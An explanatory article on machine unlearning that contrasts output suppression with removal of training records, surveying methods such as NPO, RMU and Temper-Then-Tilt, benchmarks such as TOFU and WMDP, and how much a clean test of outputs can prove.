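# Output suppression and certified unlearning: what a claim that an AI model has forgotten can and cannot promise

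## What can it mean to say that a model has forgotten something?

Machine unlearning is a field of research on changing a trained AI model so that certain data or content no longer shows in it. A person may withdraw consent for the use of her photographs, or a developer may decide that its chatbot should stop explaining how to make a toxin. In either case, the developer may later announce that the model has "forgotten" the material, which can mean two quite different things. It can mean that the model no longer produces material of a certain kind, which is a claim about outputs. It can also mean that certain training records no longer influence the model, which is a claim about what shaped the model.

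### Why a trained model holds no record to erase

A neural network is an arrangement of simple computing units joined by weights, and the weights are numbers, often billions of them. Training sets their values. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe the usual procedure. The developer starts from random weights, draws a record (in practice a small batch of them) from the training data, and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the model's prediction lies from the right answer. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

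new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss, computed at the old weights)

The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η, the learning rate, is a small constant. Training repeats this step for each record, over many passes through the data. Diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, learn in the same way. The developer adds random noise to a training picture and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts that noise (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025, *Finding Dori*). After training, the model can start from pure noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt, until a picture is left.

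After training, the developer has a file of weights with no photographs in it. The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) describes the weights as a compressed representation of the training data and concludes that there seems to be nothing to delete. Deleting the photograph from the company's disk doesn't change the weights. But the weights may still hold some of the data. The same report notes that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, reproduced accurate addresses and phone numbers from its training data.

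Two methods, NeMo and Wanda, try to remove a memorised picture from a model by finding the small group of weights assumed to store it and setting them to zero. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested both on the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 500 prompts known to bring up memorised training images. The two methods picked out inconsistent sets of weights for the same picture, and different inputs that led to the same picture produced different activity inside the model. They conclude that memorisation is spread through the network and that this pruning conceals pictures without erasing them. They tested only one, rather old model, the only one with a comprehensive public list of memorised prompts.

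The developer also cannot simply undo the steps that a record caused. In the formula above, each gradient depends on the current weights, which depend on every earlier record. If one photograph had been missing at step 1,000, the weights at step 1,001 would have been different, and so would every later gradient. Subtracting that one step would leave its later effects in place. Bourtoule and colleagues add that, when they wrote, nobody had an efficient way to measure how much one record contributes to the weights of a deep network.

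Unlike deep networks, some simpler models are built from a small set of sums, so an operator can remove a training example by subtracting it. A naive Bayes spam filter, for example, consists of counts. If 40 of 200 spam messages contain the word "prize", the filter stores the ratio 40/200. To remove one of those 40 messages, the operator changes the ratio to 39/199 and adjusts the other counts likewise, which gives exactly the filter that retraining without the message would have produced. Cao and Yang (2015) built on this observation in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, and their method cut the time to remove a sample from a malware detector from more than a day to less than a second.

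Randomness in training adds a further difficulty. The initial weights are random, the batches arrive in a random order that changes with every pass, and processors working in parallel finish at slightly different moments. In a diffusion model, the noise added to the pictures is also random. Two runs of the same procedure on the same data therefore yield different models, so researchers treat the trained model as a random variable. For a dataset D, this variable is written Θ_D, and its possible values are whole sets of weights, some more probable than others. Retraining once and comparing the two files of weights can't establish whether a model has forgotten something. As Bourtoule and colleagues point out, different weights do not show that the training data differed, and models with different training data may even end up with the same weights. A meaningful comparison has to be between the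 distributions of models that the two procedures might produce.

### One withdrawal, two claims

Suppose a company trained an image generator on ten million pictures, including 100 of one woman's photographs. She withdraws them and also wants the generator to stop making pictures that resemble them.

The withdrawal concerns records, namely her 100 photographs, which form the *forget set*. The remaining 9,999,900 pictures are the *retain set*. The *reference model* is what the company would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone. Because training is random, "the reference model" refers to a distribution of possible models, Θ_R. The company has honoured the withdrawal if its updated model follows that distribution, or one so close that two small numbers, ε and δ, bound the difference.

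Her other wish concerns outputs, and it calls for a boundary that the photographs do not supply by themselves. Which pictures count as resembling them? The *forget region* is the set of outputs on the forbidden side of that boundary. Choi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, give a worked definition. They pass sample pictures of the unwanted kind through a feature extractor f, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content, and average the results into one anchor point μ. A generated picture x then lies in the forget region when

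d(f(x), μ) < m

where d is the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and m is a margin that the developer chooses. For the woman's photographs, a narrow margin would catch only pictures close to the average of the 100, and if the photographs are varied it might miss some of the originals. A wide one would catch strangers who look like her. Nothing in the mathematics settles where m should lie.

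The two claims can now stand next to each other:

*Output suppression:* probability that an output falls in the forget region ≈ 0

*Record removal:* distribution of the updated model ≈ distribution of the reference model

Choi and colleagues state their goal in the same way as the upper line, as a probability that should go to zero, without reference to a retrained model. A developer can pursue that goal without knowing which records the model was trained on. The lower line requires an exact list of records and a fixed training procedure, but no judgement about what any picture looks like.

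Drawing up that list takes judgement. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, ask whether a person's deletion request should extend to family photographs that show other people too, or to pictures where she is only in the background. If the company deletes her 100 photographs but keeps a friend's wedding album, the reference model may still draw her face quite well. In that case, even if the company removed her records perfectly, its generator would still draw her. Conversely, a filter that checks every picture before the user sees it can block her likeness without changing any of the model's weights.

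Bogen and colleagues describe a real case of the former kind. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, so its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It still produces a recognisable Mickey Mouse when prompted with "Mickey Mouse", because the training data include people's own snapshots, such as holiday pictures from Disney World.

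### How one word came to cover both

The term "machine unlearning" comes from Cao and Yang's 2015 paper. The European Union's highest court had recently recognised a "right to be forgotten" in search results, and by October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling. Cao and Yang wanted to protect privacy, but also to repair malware detectors after an attacker had planted false training examples, and to clean up recommendation systems. A member of their laboratory had lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and his phone kept showing him news about the programme even after he deleted the search.

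Cao and Yang measured success by what they called completeness, the share of test inputs on which the updated system and a retrained one give the same prediction. A wrong answer therefore did not lower the score if the retrained system gave the same wrong answer. They already saw that randomness in training complicates the comparison, so they accepted agreement with any one of the possible retrained systems.

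Later work tightened the standard from agreement with some retrained system to an identical distribution of results, and "unlearning" came to mean removing records. From about 2016, researchers increasingly presented unlearning as a way to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 17 of this EU privacy law gives people a right to have personal data erased, although whether that right extends to trained models is still debated. *Making AI Forget You* (2019) posed the problem as how to efficiently delete individual data points from trained models. Under the resulting definition, as restated in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020), deleting a record after training must produce the same distribution of results as training without that record. Bourtoule and colleagues adopted the same criterion.

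Generative models changed this usage. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, such as "dog" or "cat", and unlearning may change its choice but not the list. A generator has no fixed list of outputs, and people began to ask for some outputs to be removed, such as instructions for weapons or pictures of Spiderman. Meanwhile, retraining had become very expensive. According to Bogen and colleagues, most methods called unlearning in generative AI now work on outputs and offer no guarantee about training data.

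Even papers that try to sort out this confusion classify the same technique differently. Gradient ascent, one of the most common techniques, runs the training step in reverse on the forget set, so that the loss on those records rises. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), classes it as "removal-intended". *Position*, a position paper by Yoon, Jun and No (2026), classes it as output suppression, because it acts on the probabilities of particular outputs and does not in general bring the model close to a retrained one. *SoK* sorts methods by their designers' intent, but also reports growing evidence that many removal-intended methods behave like suppression. The guarantee a method provides is therefore a better basis for judging a developer's claim than the intent behind it.

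### The dispute over the word

Bogen and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, keep the term "unlearning" but distinguish two meanings, the targeted *removal* of the effect of training data and the targeted *suppression* of content in outputs. They insist that neither can substitute for the other. They have no general preference for removal, and they suspect that in many policy disputes the interested parties really care about suppression.

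Yoon and colleagues would more strictly reserve "machine unlearning" for closeness to the reference model, given a precisely specified forget set, and call everything else suppression, editing, obfuscation or refusal. They argue, in part, that many requests to "forget" have no definite content until somebody writes a policy. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the films, and the training data doesn't determine which. They also object that many evaluations count it as success when a model's answers stop matching a reference text. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score on such a test, whereas a retrained model would often give a partly correct answer from general knowledge. The test can also miss abilities the model gained from the data, which may matter most. If a developer trained a model on another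 company's mathematical reasoning without permission, the model might refuse every question in that dataset and still be better at mathematics because of the training.

One objection Yoon and colleagues consider is that people who ask for forgetting usually fear exposure, so a system that reliably withholds the information may be all they need. They concede that this is often enough when the aim is to control outputs, but argue that it falls short when the influence of the data itself must be removed or when the forgetting must survive later changes to the model.

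A more practical objection is that nobody can retrain a frontier model for each request, because retraining is prohibitively expensive and the developer may no longer have the original pipeline or know where all the data came from. Yoon and colleagues answer that a definition doesn't change because it is hard to meet. A developer without a reference model can name a substitute, such as the last version saved before the disputed data entered training, or call the work something other than unlearning. This answer is logically sound, but it means that very little of what developers now do to their largest models would count as unlearning.

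Others doubt that the retrained model is the right standard, since it may invent answers when the evidence is gone, or give the "forgotten" answer because the retain set also contains it. Yoon and colleagues reply that both are consequences of removal, and that anyone who wants the model to stay silent regardless is asking for a policy on outputs. They concede most to the suggestion that "unlearning" remain an umbrella term with qualifiers, as in "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", which they call a reasonable compromise provided that each qualifier also specifies what counts as evidence.

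In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, a rival proposal from the same year, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) reverse this vocabulary, calling record removal "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour. Their example is a forget set of two circles and one star, taken from a dataset with many other circles and few other stars. After untraining, the model still recognises the circles, because it could have learned them from the remaining data, but gets the star wrong. After unlearning, it would fail on both shapes. Their standard for unlearning is again a retrained model, one that never saw *any* example of the concept, whether or not the example was in the forget set. In the woman's case, this would mean training without any picture of her, including those in the wedding album. This is record removal with a larger forget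 set, and Triantafillou and colleagues note that the two goals coincide when the forget set contains every example of the concept. A complete set may not exist for an ability learned from countless different examples, and they leave those cases outside their definition.

They also reject the compromise of adding qualifiers, because "data unlearning" could refer either to what the developer fed into the procedure or to what came out. Two proposals from 2026 use "unlearning" for different goals, so a reader who sees the word in a developer's announcement has to find out whether the developer compared the model with a retrained model, and if so what data that model was trained on, or only with a description of outputs that should no longer appear.

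## How is a generative model made to avoid a forbidden region?

To suppress outputs, a developer defines a forbidden region of outputs and then changes the model, or the system around it, so that those outputs become rare. Papers on the subject mostly propose better ways to change the model, but their results also depend heavily on how the region is defined.

### Drawing the boundary

In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, Choi and colleagues tried to stop a generator from drawing ships. Their forget region contains every generated picture within a cosine distance m of the forget class's average features, which they computed from 512 pictures of ships. They tried several values of the margin m, and 0.34 worked best. At 0.30 or below, the region missed some of the ships, and traces of them remained in the output. At 0.40 or above, the region included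 parts of neighbouring classes, and pictures of other things got worse. If cosine distance has its usual meaning, one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, then margins of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.40 correspond to angles of about 46, 49 and 53 degrees, so only a few degrees separate a region that is too small from one that is too large.

The boundary can also follow individual records. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, define suppression as

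P( similarity of x to the forget set ≥ s ) ≤ t

where x is a generated sample and s and t are thresholds that the developer sets. They write these thresholds as δ and ε, the same letters that appear in certificates of unlearning, where they measure something else. In their experiments a classifier draws the line, and they count the share of generated pictures that it assigns to the forbidden class.

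Dangerous knowledge is harder to delimit, because a published list of it would help attackers. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that cover precursors to the most dangerous knowledge, its components and closely related topics, but not that knowledge itself. A developer who uses the benchmark has to assume that a model's knowledge of this material tracks its knowledge of the most dangerous material.

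When a model answers prompts, a set of forbidden outputs does not fully specify what it must avoid. In *Generative Model Unlearning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also ask for a criterion for whether the forbidden content is present, the range of queries over which it must stay absent, and the nearby content that must survive. Suppose a generator draws the woman from the earlier example in 0.1% of its responses to her name, but in 30% of its responses to a detailed description of her face. A test that uses only her name gives 0.1%. Feng and colleagues would also report the worst case over the permitted rewordings, which is 30% here.

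### Filtering the output

The simplest method leaves the model alone and checks what comes out. In rejection sampling, the system draws an output from the model's distribution p, discards it if a classifier places it in the forget region R, and draws again. Users then receive an output x with probability

q(x) = p(x) / (1 − p(R)) if x lies outside R, and 0 if it lies inside

where p(R) is the probability that the unfiltered model lands in the region. If 10% of the model's pictures are forbidden, every permitted picture becomes 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as likely, and the system needs 1.11 draws per picture on average. The proportions among the permitted pictures do not change at all. The weak point is the classifier. If it misses 2% of the forbidden pictures, about 0.2% of what users see is still forbidden.

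A filter can also lower probabilities without setting them to zero. Feng and colleagues give a general form for a prompt x and an answer y:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(−η s(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here s is a penalty score, η sets its strength, and Z rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. If s is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, a very large η gives rejection sampling again. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a developer can apply such a penalty at every step. Ren and colleagues describe a version with a second model, the assistant, which is trained to remember the forget set and forget everything else. The system subtracts a multiple of the assistant's token scores from those of the main model. Where the assistant scores one token far above the rest, that token becomes unlikely. On other subjects the assistant scores tokens roughly equally,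 so the subtraction changes little.

These methods all leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without the filter gets the original outputs. They suit a company that serves its model over the internet better than one that publishes the weights.

### Pushing down particular answers

Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, often changes the weights far too much. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Negative Preference Optimization*. A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the training text, which has no upper limit. Even when the forbidden answer's probability is near zero and no further change is needed, the gradient does not shrink. In the simple classifier they analyse, it stays roughly constant in size, so each further step moves the model about as far as the last. When they ran gradient ascent by itself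 on a language model, the model's performance on other tasks soon fell to zero and it wrote gibberish.

Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), comes from a way of training chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected answers, which are the records in the forget set. Let r be the new model's probability for such an answer divided by the original model's. The loss is

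L = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

with β a positive constant. Differentiating it shows that each record receives the gradient-ascent push multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, the multiplier is 1, and the two methods agree. With β = 1, once an answer has become a hundred times less likely than it was, the multiplier is about 0.02 and the push has almost stopped. As β approaches zero the multiplier stays at 1, and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

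NPO may alter every weight in the model, and nothing in its loss protects other abilities, so developers commonly add an ordinary training loss on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves a model towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does. But their theorem concerns only the speed of the damage, and Ren and colleagues note that no theory yet guarantees that methods based on gradient ascent erase the influence of the records to be removed.

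The usual test is TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them (train it a little further) and then try to make it forget some. Because the authors are invented, the model can't have learned about them elsewhere, and retraining without the forgotten ones takes little enough computation to provide a comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that earlier methods worked poorly even when the model had to forget only a tenth of the data, while methods based on NPO gave reasonable results for half of it or more.

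### Scrambling what the model makes of a topic

Gradient ascent and NPO act on the probability of particular answers. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts earlier, on the model's activations, the lists of numbers into which each layer turns a text. It originated with Li and colleagues, although the current text of their paper calls the method Contrastive Unlearn Tuning. Ren and colleagues write the objective as

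average of ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α × average of ‖h(x_r) − h_old(x_r)‖²

where h(x) stands for the activations at one chosen layer, x_f for a text on the forbidden topic and x_r for a harmless one. The vector u is a random direction, fixed in advance, c sets how far along it the activations should go, and α balances the two terms. Training adjusts a few consecutive layers. On dangerous texts they learn to pass on the same meaningless vector, and on harmless ones they pass on what they did before. The later layers keep their weights, and with them whatever those weights encode about the topic.

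Activations grow longer in deeper layers, so using a fixed constant c to force them towards a short vector makes training unstable there. A later variant scales the target to the original length of each text's activations, which lets the method work at any layer.

Li and colleagues report that their method significantly lowered scores on the WMDP questions and mostly preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes the same pattern for the biology questions, but adds that the method requires a lot of computation and that nobody can tell from the weights what it changed. Some of this knowledge is useful to defenders, so Li and colleagues suggest that a provider serve the altered model to the public and the original to approved virologists and security professionals. That is a sensible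 way to control access to dangerous knowledge, but it would not help someone who had withdrawn her photographs, because the original model would still be in use.

### Sending the probability elsewhere

If an image generator stops drawing ships, it has to draw something else from the same random noise, and a crude method may produce only noise or smears. Choi and colleagues address this with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Let x_old be the picture that the original generator makes from some noise, and x the new generator's picture from the same noise. The cost is

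λ × (m − d(f(x), μ)) if x lies inside the forget region
τ × ‖x_old − x‖² if x lies outside it

where d(f(x), μ) is again the distance to the forget class's average, and λ and τ are weights. The upper line pushes a forbidden picture outwards until it crosses the margin, and the lower line keeps a permitted picture as it was. Ordinary optimal transport would require the outputs to match a target distribution exactly, ships included. The *unbalanced* version permits a mismatch and charges for it, and with the charge that Choi and colleagues use, pictures unlike any real class are especially expensive. The cheapest course is then to turn ships into members of other classes. The developer needs pictures of ships to compute the average, but no retained pictures at all.

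Choi and colleagues argue that when the penalty is large, the best possible solution leaves no probability in the forbidden region. In their tests, training only partly achieved this. They forbade cars, frogs and ships in turn, and counted forbidden pictures with a classifier that was not used in training. On one generator, their method reduced the number of forbidden pictures by 85.5% on average, compared with 74.2% for gradient ascent. They measured the quality of the other pictures by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures; lower is better. The FID rose from 4.6 to 7.0 with their method and to 147 with gradient ascent. On another generator, their method reduced forbidden pictures by 92.4% and raised the FID from 8.0 to 19.5.

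These averages don't show the trade-off between suppression and image quality. For cars on the former generator, gradient ascent and two other rival methods suppressed more (88% to 91%, against 80%) but produced worse images (an FID of 41 to 160, against 9.9). When Choi and colleagues strengthened the penalty by raising λ from 1 to 5, both the suppression and the other pictures got worse.

Simone, Bacciu and Ma (2025), in *ContinualFlow*, specify the desired distribution directly. They build on flow matching, which trains a network to move a starting point x₀ gradually to a finished sample x₁. At a point part of the way along the line between them, the network must predict the direction of travel, x₁ − x₀, and the loss is its squared error. ContinualFlow takes both ends from the original model's outputs and multiplies each pair's loss by a weight w(x₁), which is small when x₁ looks forbidden.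 The weight comes from an "energy" function that scores how undesirable a sample is. If a classifier gives a probability C that the sample is forbidden, the weight can be

w = (1 − C)^λ / ((1 − C)^λ + C^λ)

With λ = 1, a sample that the classifier considers 90% likely to be forbidden counts for a tenth. With λ = 5 it counts for less than one fifty-thousandth. The developer needs a classifier but no forget set.

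Their theorem states that the weighted loss has the same gradient, up to a constant factor, as ordinary flow matching towards the distribution

q(x) ∝ q₀(x) × w(x)

where q₀ is the distribution of the original outputs. The proof is short, because weighting samples from q₀ by w has the same effect on an average as drawing them from q. This is a softened version of the filter's formula, now built into a trained network. It is a theorem about reaching a target distribution of outputs. The records that shaped q₀ appear nowhere in it, so it can't establish that any of them has lost its influence. In the image experiments, moreover, a first flow still turns noise into a compressed picture, and the reweighted flow then transforms the result.

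An experiment by Simone and colleagues shows how suppression differs from removal. They used ContinualFlow to suppress odd digits in a generator of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). A classifier then found odd digits in 0.05% of the new outputs, compared with 0.50% of the outputs of a model retrained on even digits alone, presumably because some badly drawn even digits looked like odd ones. ContinualFlow therefore did ten times better than retraining at suppression, but record removal aims to match the retrained model, so by that standard the gap is a departure from the target. The even digits got slightly worse, with a statistical distance from real ones of 0.0020, compared with 0.0004 after retraining and 0.0039 after fine-tuning on even digits. Simone and colleagues also reversed the energy function and got the odd digits back without using any real examples of them. They present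 this as a useful feature, which it would be for a developer who wants to be able to turn the suppression off.

### Training on the rest without relearning the forbidden part

Another approach keeps training the model on the retain set while trying to prevent that training from reinforcing the forget set. This is hard because training on similar records changes the weights in similar ways. Before unlearning, Mandal and Gottwald measured a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the gradients for Labradors and golden retrievers, so a training step that improves the model on one breed also improves it on the other.

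Write g_r for the gradient of the loss on the retain set and g_f for that on the forget set. A technique called gradient surgery, in the version that Mandal and Gottwald prefer, subtracts from g_r the part that points along g_f:

g_r − ((g_r · g_f) / (g_f · g_f)) × g_f

The result is perpendicular to g_f, so a small step along it leaves the loss on the forget set nearly unchanged while the model improves on everything else. Their own method, unlearning via orthogonalisation (UNO), makes the two gradients themselves more nearly perpendicular by adding a term to the loss:

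loss on the retain set + β × cos²(angle between g_r and g_f)

Each step takes longer because the computer must calculate how the angle changes with the weights, but far fewer steps are needed. UNO can alter every weight, and it needs both sets of data.

Mandal and Gottwald made a small generator forget the digit 1, running each method until a classifier identified fewer than 2% of the generator's images as ones. UNO took 0.055 seconds and gradient surgery about one second. The FID (lower is better) rose from 20.7 for the original model to 21.8 after UNO and 23.0 after surgery. Gradient ascent was faster still but ruined the images, with an FID of 612. The ones mostly became eights, the digit whose region shares the most border with theirs in the model's internal map of the digits.

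In a generator of celebrity faces, UNO cut the share of male outputs from about 29% to below 2% in about half a second. The altered faces also smiled more broadly, and those that were already female wore more eye make-up. UNO had shifted the outputs as a whole away from features associated with male faces in the training pictures. Counting forbidden outputs would not reveal this shift.

The target is 2% because the classifier is wrong about 2% of the time on these datasets. For a larger generator trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the classifier was wrong about 18% of the time, so Mandal and Gottwald set the target at 18%. That generator can therefore count as "unlearned" even if the classifier still labels nearly one in five of its pictures as a golden retriever.

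### Flattening the model before filtering it

Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *Temper-Then-Tilt*, return to leaving the original model alone, but aim at the distribution of the retained data. They treat the original model's distribution p as a mixture:

p = (1 − γ) p_r + γ p_f

where p_r is the distribution of retained data, p_f that of the forget set, and γ the forget set's share. By Bayes' rule, p_r(z) is proportional to p(z) times the probability that z came from the retained part. A developer can train a classifier to estimate that probability and multiply it in, which they call tilting.

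Tilting fails on material that the model has memorised firmly. Suppose the original model continues a private sentence with the private word 99% of the time and with a harmless word 1% of the time. The classifier, which is rather good, gives the private word a 2% chance of being legitimate and the harmless word a 98% chance. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.0198 and 0.0098, so after rescaling the private word still has a probability of 67%. Tempering, which is applied before the tilt, raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T, which flattens the peaks. The private word's final probability then drops to 17% with T = 2 and to 6% with T = 4.

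Block and colleagues measure the result with two quantities. The *Retain Error* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p_r to the new distribution, a standard measure of mismatch that counts only places where retained data occur. A distribution can score well on it and still leak, because it ignores places where only the forget set has weight. The *Forget Error* covers those places by averaging the absolute difference between the two distributions over p_f. Let e be the classifier's excess loss over the best possible classifier, and M the height of the highest peak in p_f. Without tempering, they prove that

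Retain Error ≤ e / (1 − γ)
Forget Error ≤ M × √(2e / (1 − γ))

With γ = 0.05 and e = 0.001, the bound on the Retain Error is about 0.001 whatever the peak. The bound on the Forget Error is 0.05 for M = 1 but 46 for M = 1,000, which is too loose to guarantee much. In some constructed cases, the error does grow in proportion to M. Tempering replaces M by M^(1/T) in the bound, but better classifiers then reduce the bound more slowly, and the flattening itself adds an error and distorts the retained material.

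They tested the method on TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's eight-billion-weight language model, and trained a classifier 0.03% of its size. Forget quality in the table is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the altered model's answers about the forgotten authors with a retrained model's. A value near zero means the two sets of answers clearly differ. A high value means the test found no clear difference, which doesn't show that there is none. Utility measures how much the model's answers on other subjects overlap with the correct ones. The original model scores 0.948. SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

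| Method | Forget quality, 5% of authors | Utility, 5% | Forget quality, 10% of authors | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.875 | 0.000 | 0.950 |
| NPO | 0.793 | 0.713 | 0.185 | 0.521 |
| SimNPO | 0.745 | 0.786 | 0.536 | 0.840 |
| RMU | 0.532 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Temper-Then-Tilt | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.671 | 0.899 |

Block and colleagues tuned every method for forget quality first, which helps explain why RMU, designed for whole fields of knowledge, lost all its usefulness here. They also introduced this utility measure themselves. On TOFU's own measure, which includes the probability that a model gives to correct answers, SimNPO scores higher (0.653 against 0.612 when forgetting 5%). This is because the flattening reduced the average probability of a correct answer about the retained authors from 0.99 to 0.42, although the model's text hardly changed.

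Temper-Then-Tilt targets p_r, so it comes closer in spirit to record removal than the other methods do. But its theorems concern the samples the combined system produces, and they assume the original model has correctly learned the distribution of its training data. They cover only continuous data generated without a prompt, so the support for language models is experimental. The original weights, which were trained partly on the forget set, remain in use at every step, and the developer also trains the added classifier on the forget set.

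## If tests find no forbidden outputs, how sure can one be?

The best possible result of a suppression test is zero forbidden outputs. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 outputs from an altered model, runs a detector over them and finds none in the forget region. The true rate of forbidden outputs may still be above zero, but a short calculation shows how high it could plausibly be.

### The limit that a clean test sets

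Let p be the probability that a single output is forbidden. If the outputs are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1%, a run of 10,000 clean outputs would occur about once in 22,000 tests, so the developer can dismiss that rate. With p = 0.01%, it would occur in 37% of tests, so that rate remains quite possible. By convention, statisticians draw the line at 5%:

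(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 10,000 clean samples, the limit is 0.03%. If the public requests 100 million outputs, up to about 30,000 of them may be forbidden. The developer would need about 300 million clean samples to bring the limit down to one in 100 million.

This is a limit "with 95% confidence", which means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean test would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on which rates were likely before the test.

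The same reasoning works when the test finds forbidden outputs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, a formula from 1934 that covers any number of hits. A single hit in 10,000 samples raises the upper limit on the probability of a forbidden output from 0.030% to 0.047%. The paper also covers partial leaks, such as an answer that reproduces 60% of a private text. With 95% confidence, the probability of a leak above any chosen size is at most the share of samples above that size plus √(3/(2n)), where n is the number of samples. With 10,000 samples the added term is 1.2%, about forty times the zero-hit limit, because this bound has to hold for every size at once.

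### What the calculation assumes

If forbidden outputs occur at a rate p and a detector misses 20% of them at random, it flags them at a rate of only 0.8p. A clean test of n samples then shows that 0.8p is at most 3/n, which raises the limit on p to 3.75/n. For 10,000 samples, that is about 0.037%, or 37,000 outputs in 100 million. This correction works only if the misses are random. A detector that recognises faces in photographs but not in drawings will flag no drawings however many samples the developer takes, so the test sets no limit on drawings.

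The test prompts must also resemble the prompts that users write. The earlier generator draws a woman in 30% of its responses to a detailed description of her face. If one user prompt in 1,000 is such a description, these prompts add 0.03 percentage points to the true rate. That equals the whole limit from 10,000 clean samples, and a test that contains no descriptions will miss all of it. The limit doesn't apply to people who search for a prompt that works, because they don't choose prompts at random.

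Repeating the same prompts makes a test look larger than it is. Suppose the 10,000 samples come from 100 prompts, each used 100 times, and that 1% of users' prompts bring up the forbidden material every time. The chance that none of the 100 test prompts does so is 37%. The test then gives only as much evidence as 100 samples, and its limit is about 3%.

Many tests of language models use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, so each prompt has exactly one answer. If a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 60% and a private name 40%, a greedy test will never show the name, although two in five users would see it if answers were sampled. Scholten and colleagues found this problem in a version of Meta's Llama 2 altered to forget the Harry Potter books. Greedy decoding suggested that the knowledge was gone, but sampling produced correct answers,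 and for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10%. These bounds apply to the prompts they tested, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot cover every possible input.

Finally, the developer must not use the test to choose the model. During unlearning, a developer typically saves many versions (checkpoints) and releases the best. Suppose there are 20, each with a true rate of 0.03%, and the developer tests each on its own 10,000 samples. Each has a 5% chance of producing no hits, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To correct for this, the developer can retest the chosen version on fresh samples, or divide the 5% by 20 from the start, which doubles the limit to 0.06%.

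### What the common benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for unlearning mostly report scores rather than limits on a rate, and the scores differ in what they are compared with. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, chose a comparison with a retrained model. They had the language model GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each invented author, and they ask models to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the 200 authors. For each question they compute a *truth ratio*:

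R = (average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length)) / P(right answer, reworded)^(1/length)

P is the probability the model gives to an answer after reading the question, and the exponent turns it into an average probability per token, so that long answers aren't penalised for their length. Each question has five wrong answers. The right answer is reworded because training inflates the probability of the exact phrasing it used. One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. If a model gives the reworded right answer ("historical fiction") 0.4 per token and the wrong ones ("romance" and so on) 0.1 on average, R is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and the model evidently still gives the right answer a higher probability. This can reveal knowledge in a model that no longer produces the original answer.

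Maini and colleagues compute the *Forget Quality* p-value with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative curves of truth ratios for the altered model and a retrained model. The p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ when they compared a model trained on all the authors with one trained without the forgotten 10%. None of the four methods they tried on the smallest forget set reached 0.05, the usual threshold.

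A small test supports only a weak claim under the zero-hit limit, but it gives a good score when the measure is a p-value, because it has little power to detect a difference. Under the standard large-sample formula, a test with 2 authors and 40 questions allows a gap of up to about 0.30 between the two curves before the p-value falls below 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the limit is about 0.10. The comparison also uses a single retrained model to represent a distribution of them. A 2023 competition on unlearning addressed this by using more than 500 copies of each model, an approach Maini and colleagues considered unaffordable for language models.

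Block and colleagues rely on the same test for a related reason. Their theorems bound the Retain Error and the Forget Error, but nobody can calculate either for a language model, because each is an average over too many possible texts to enumerate.

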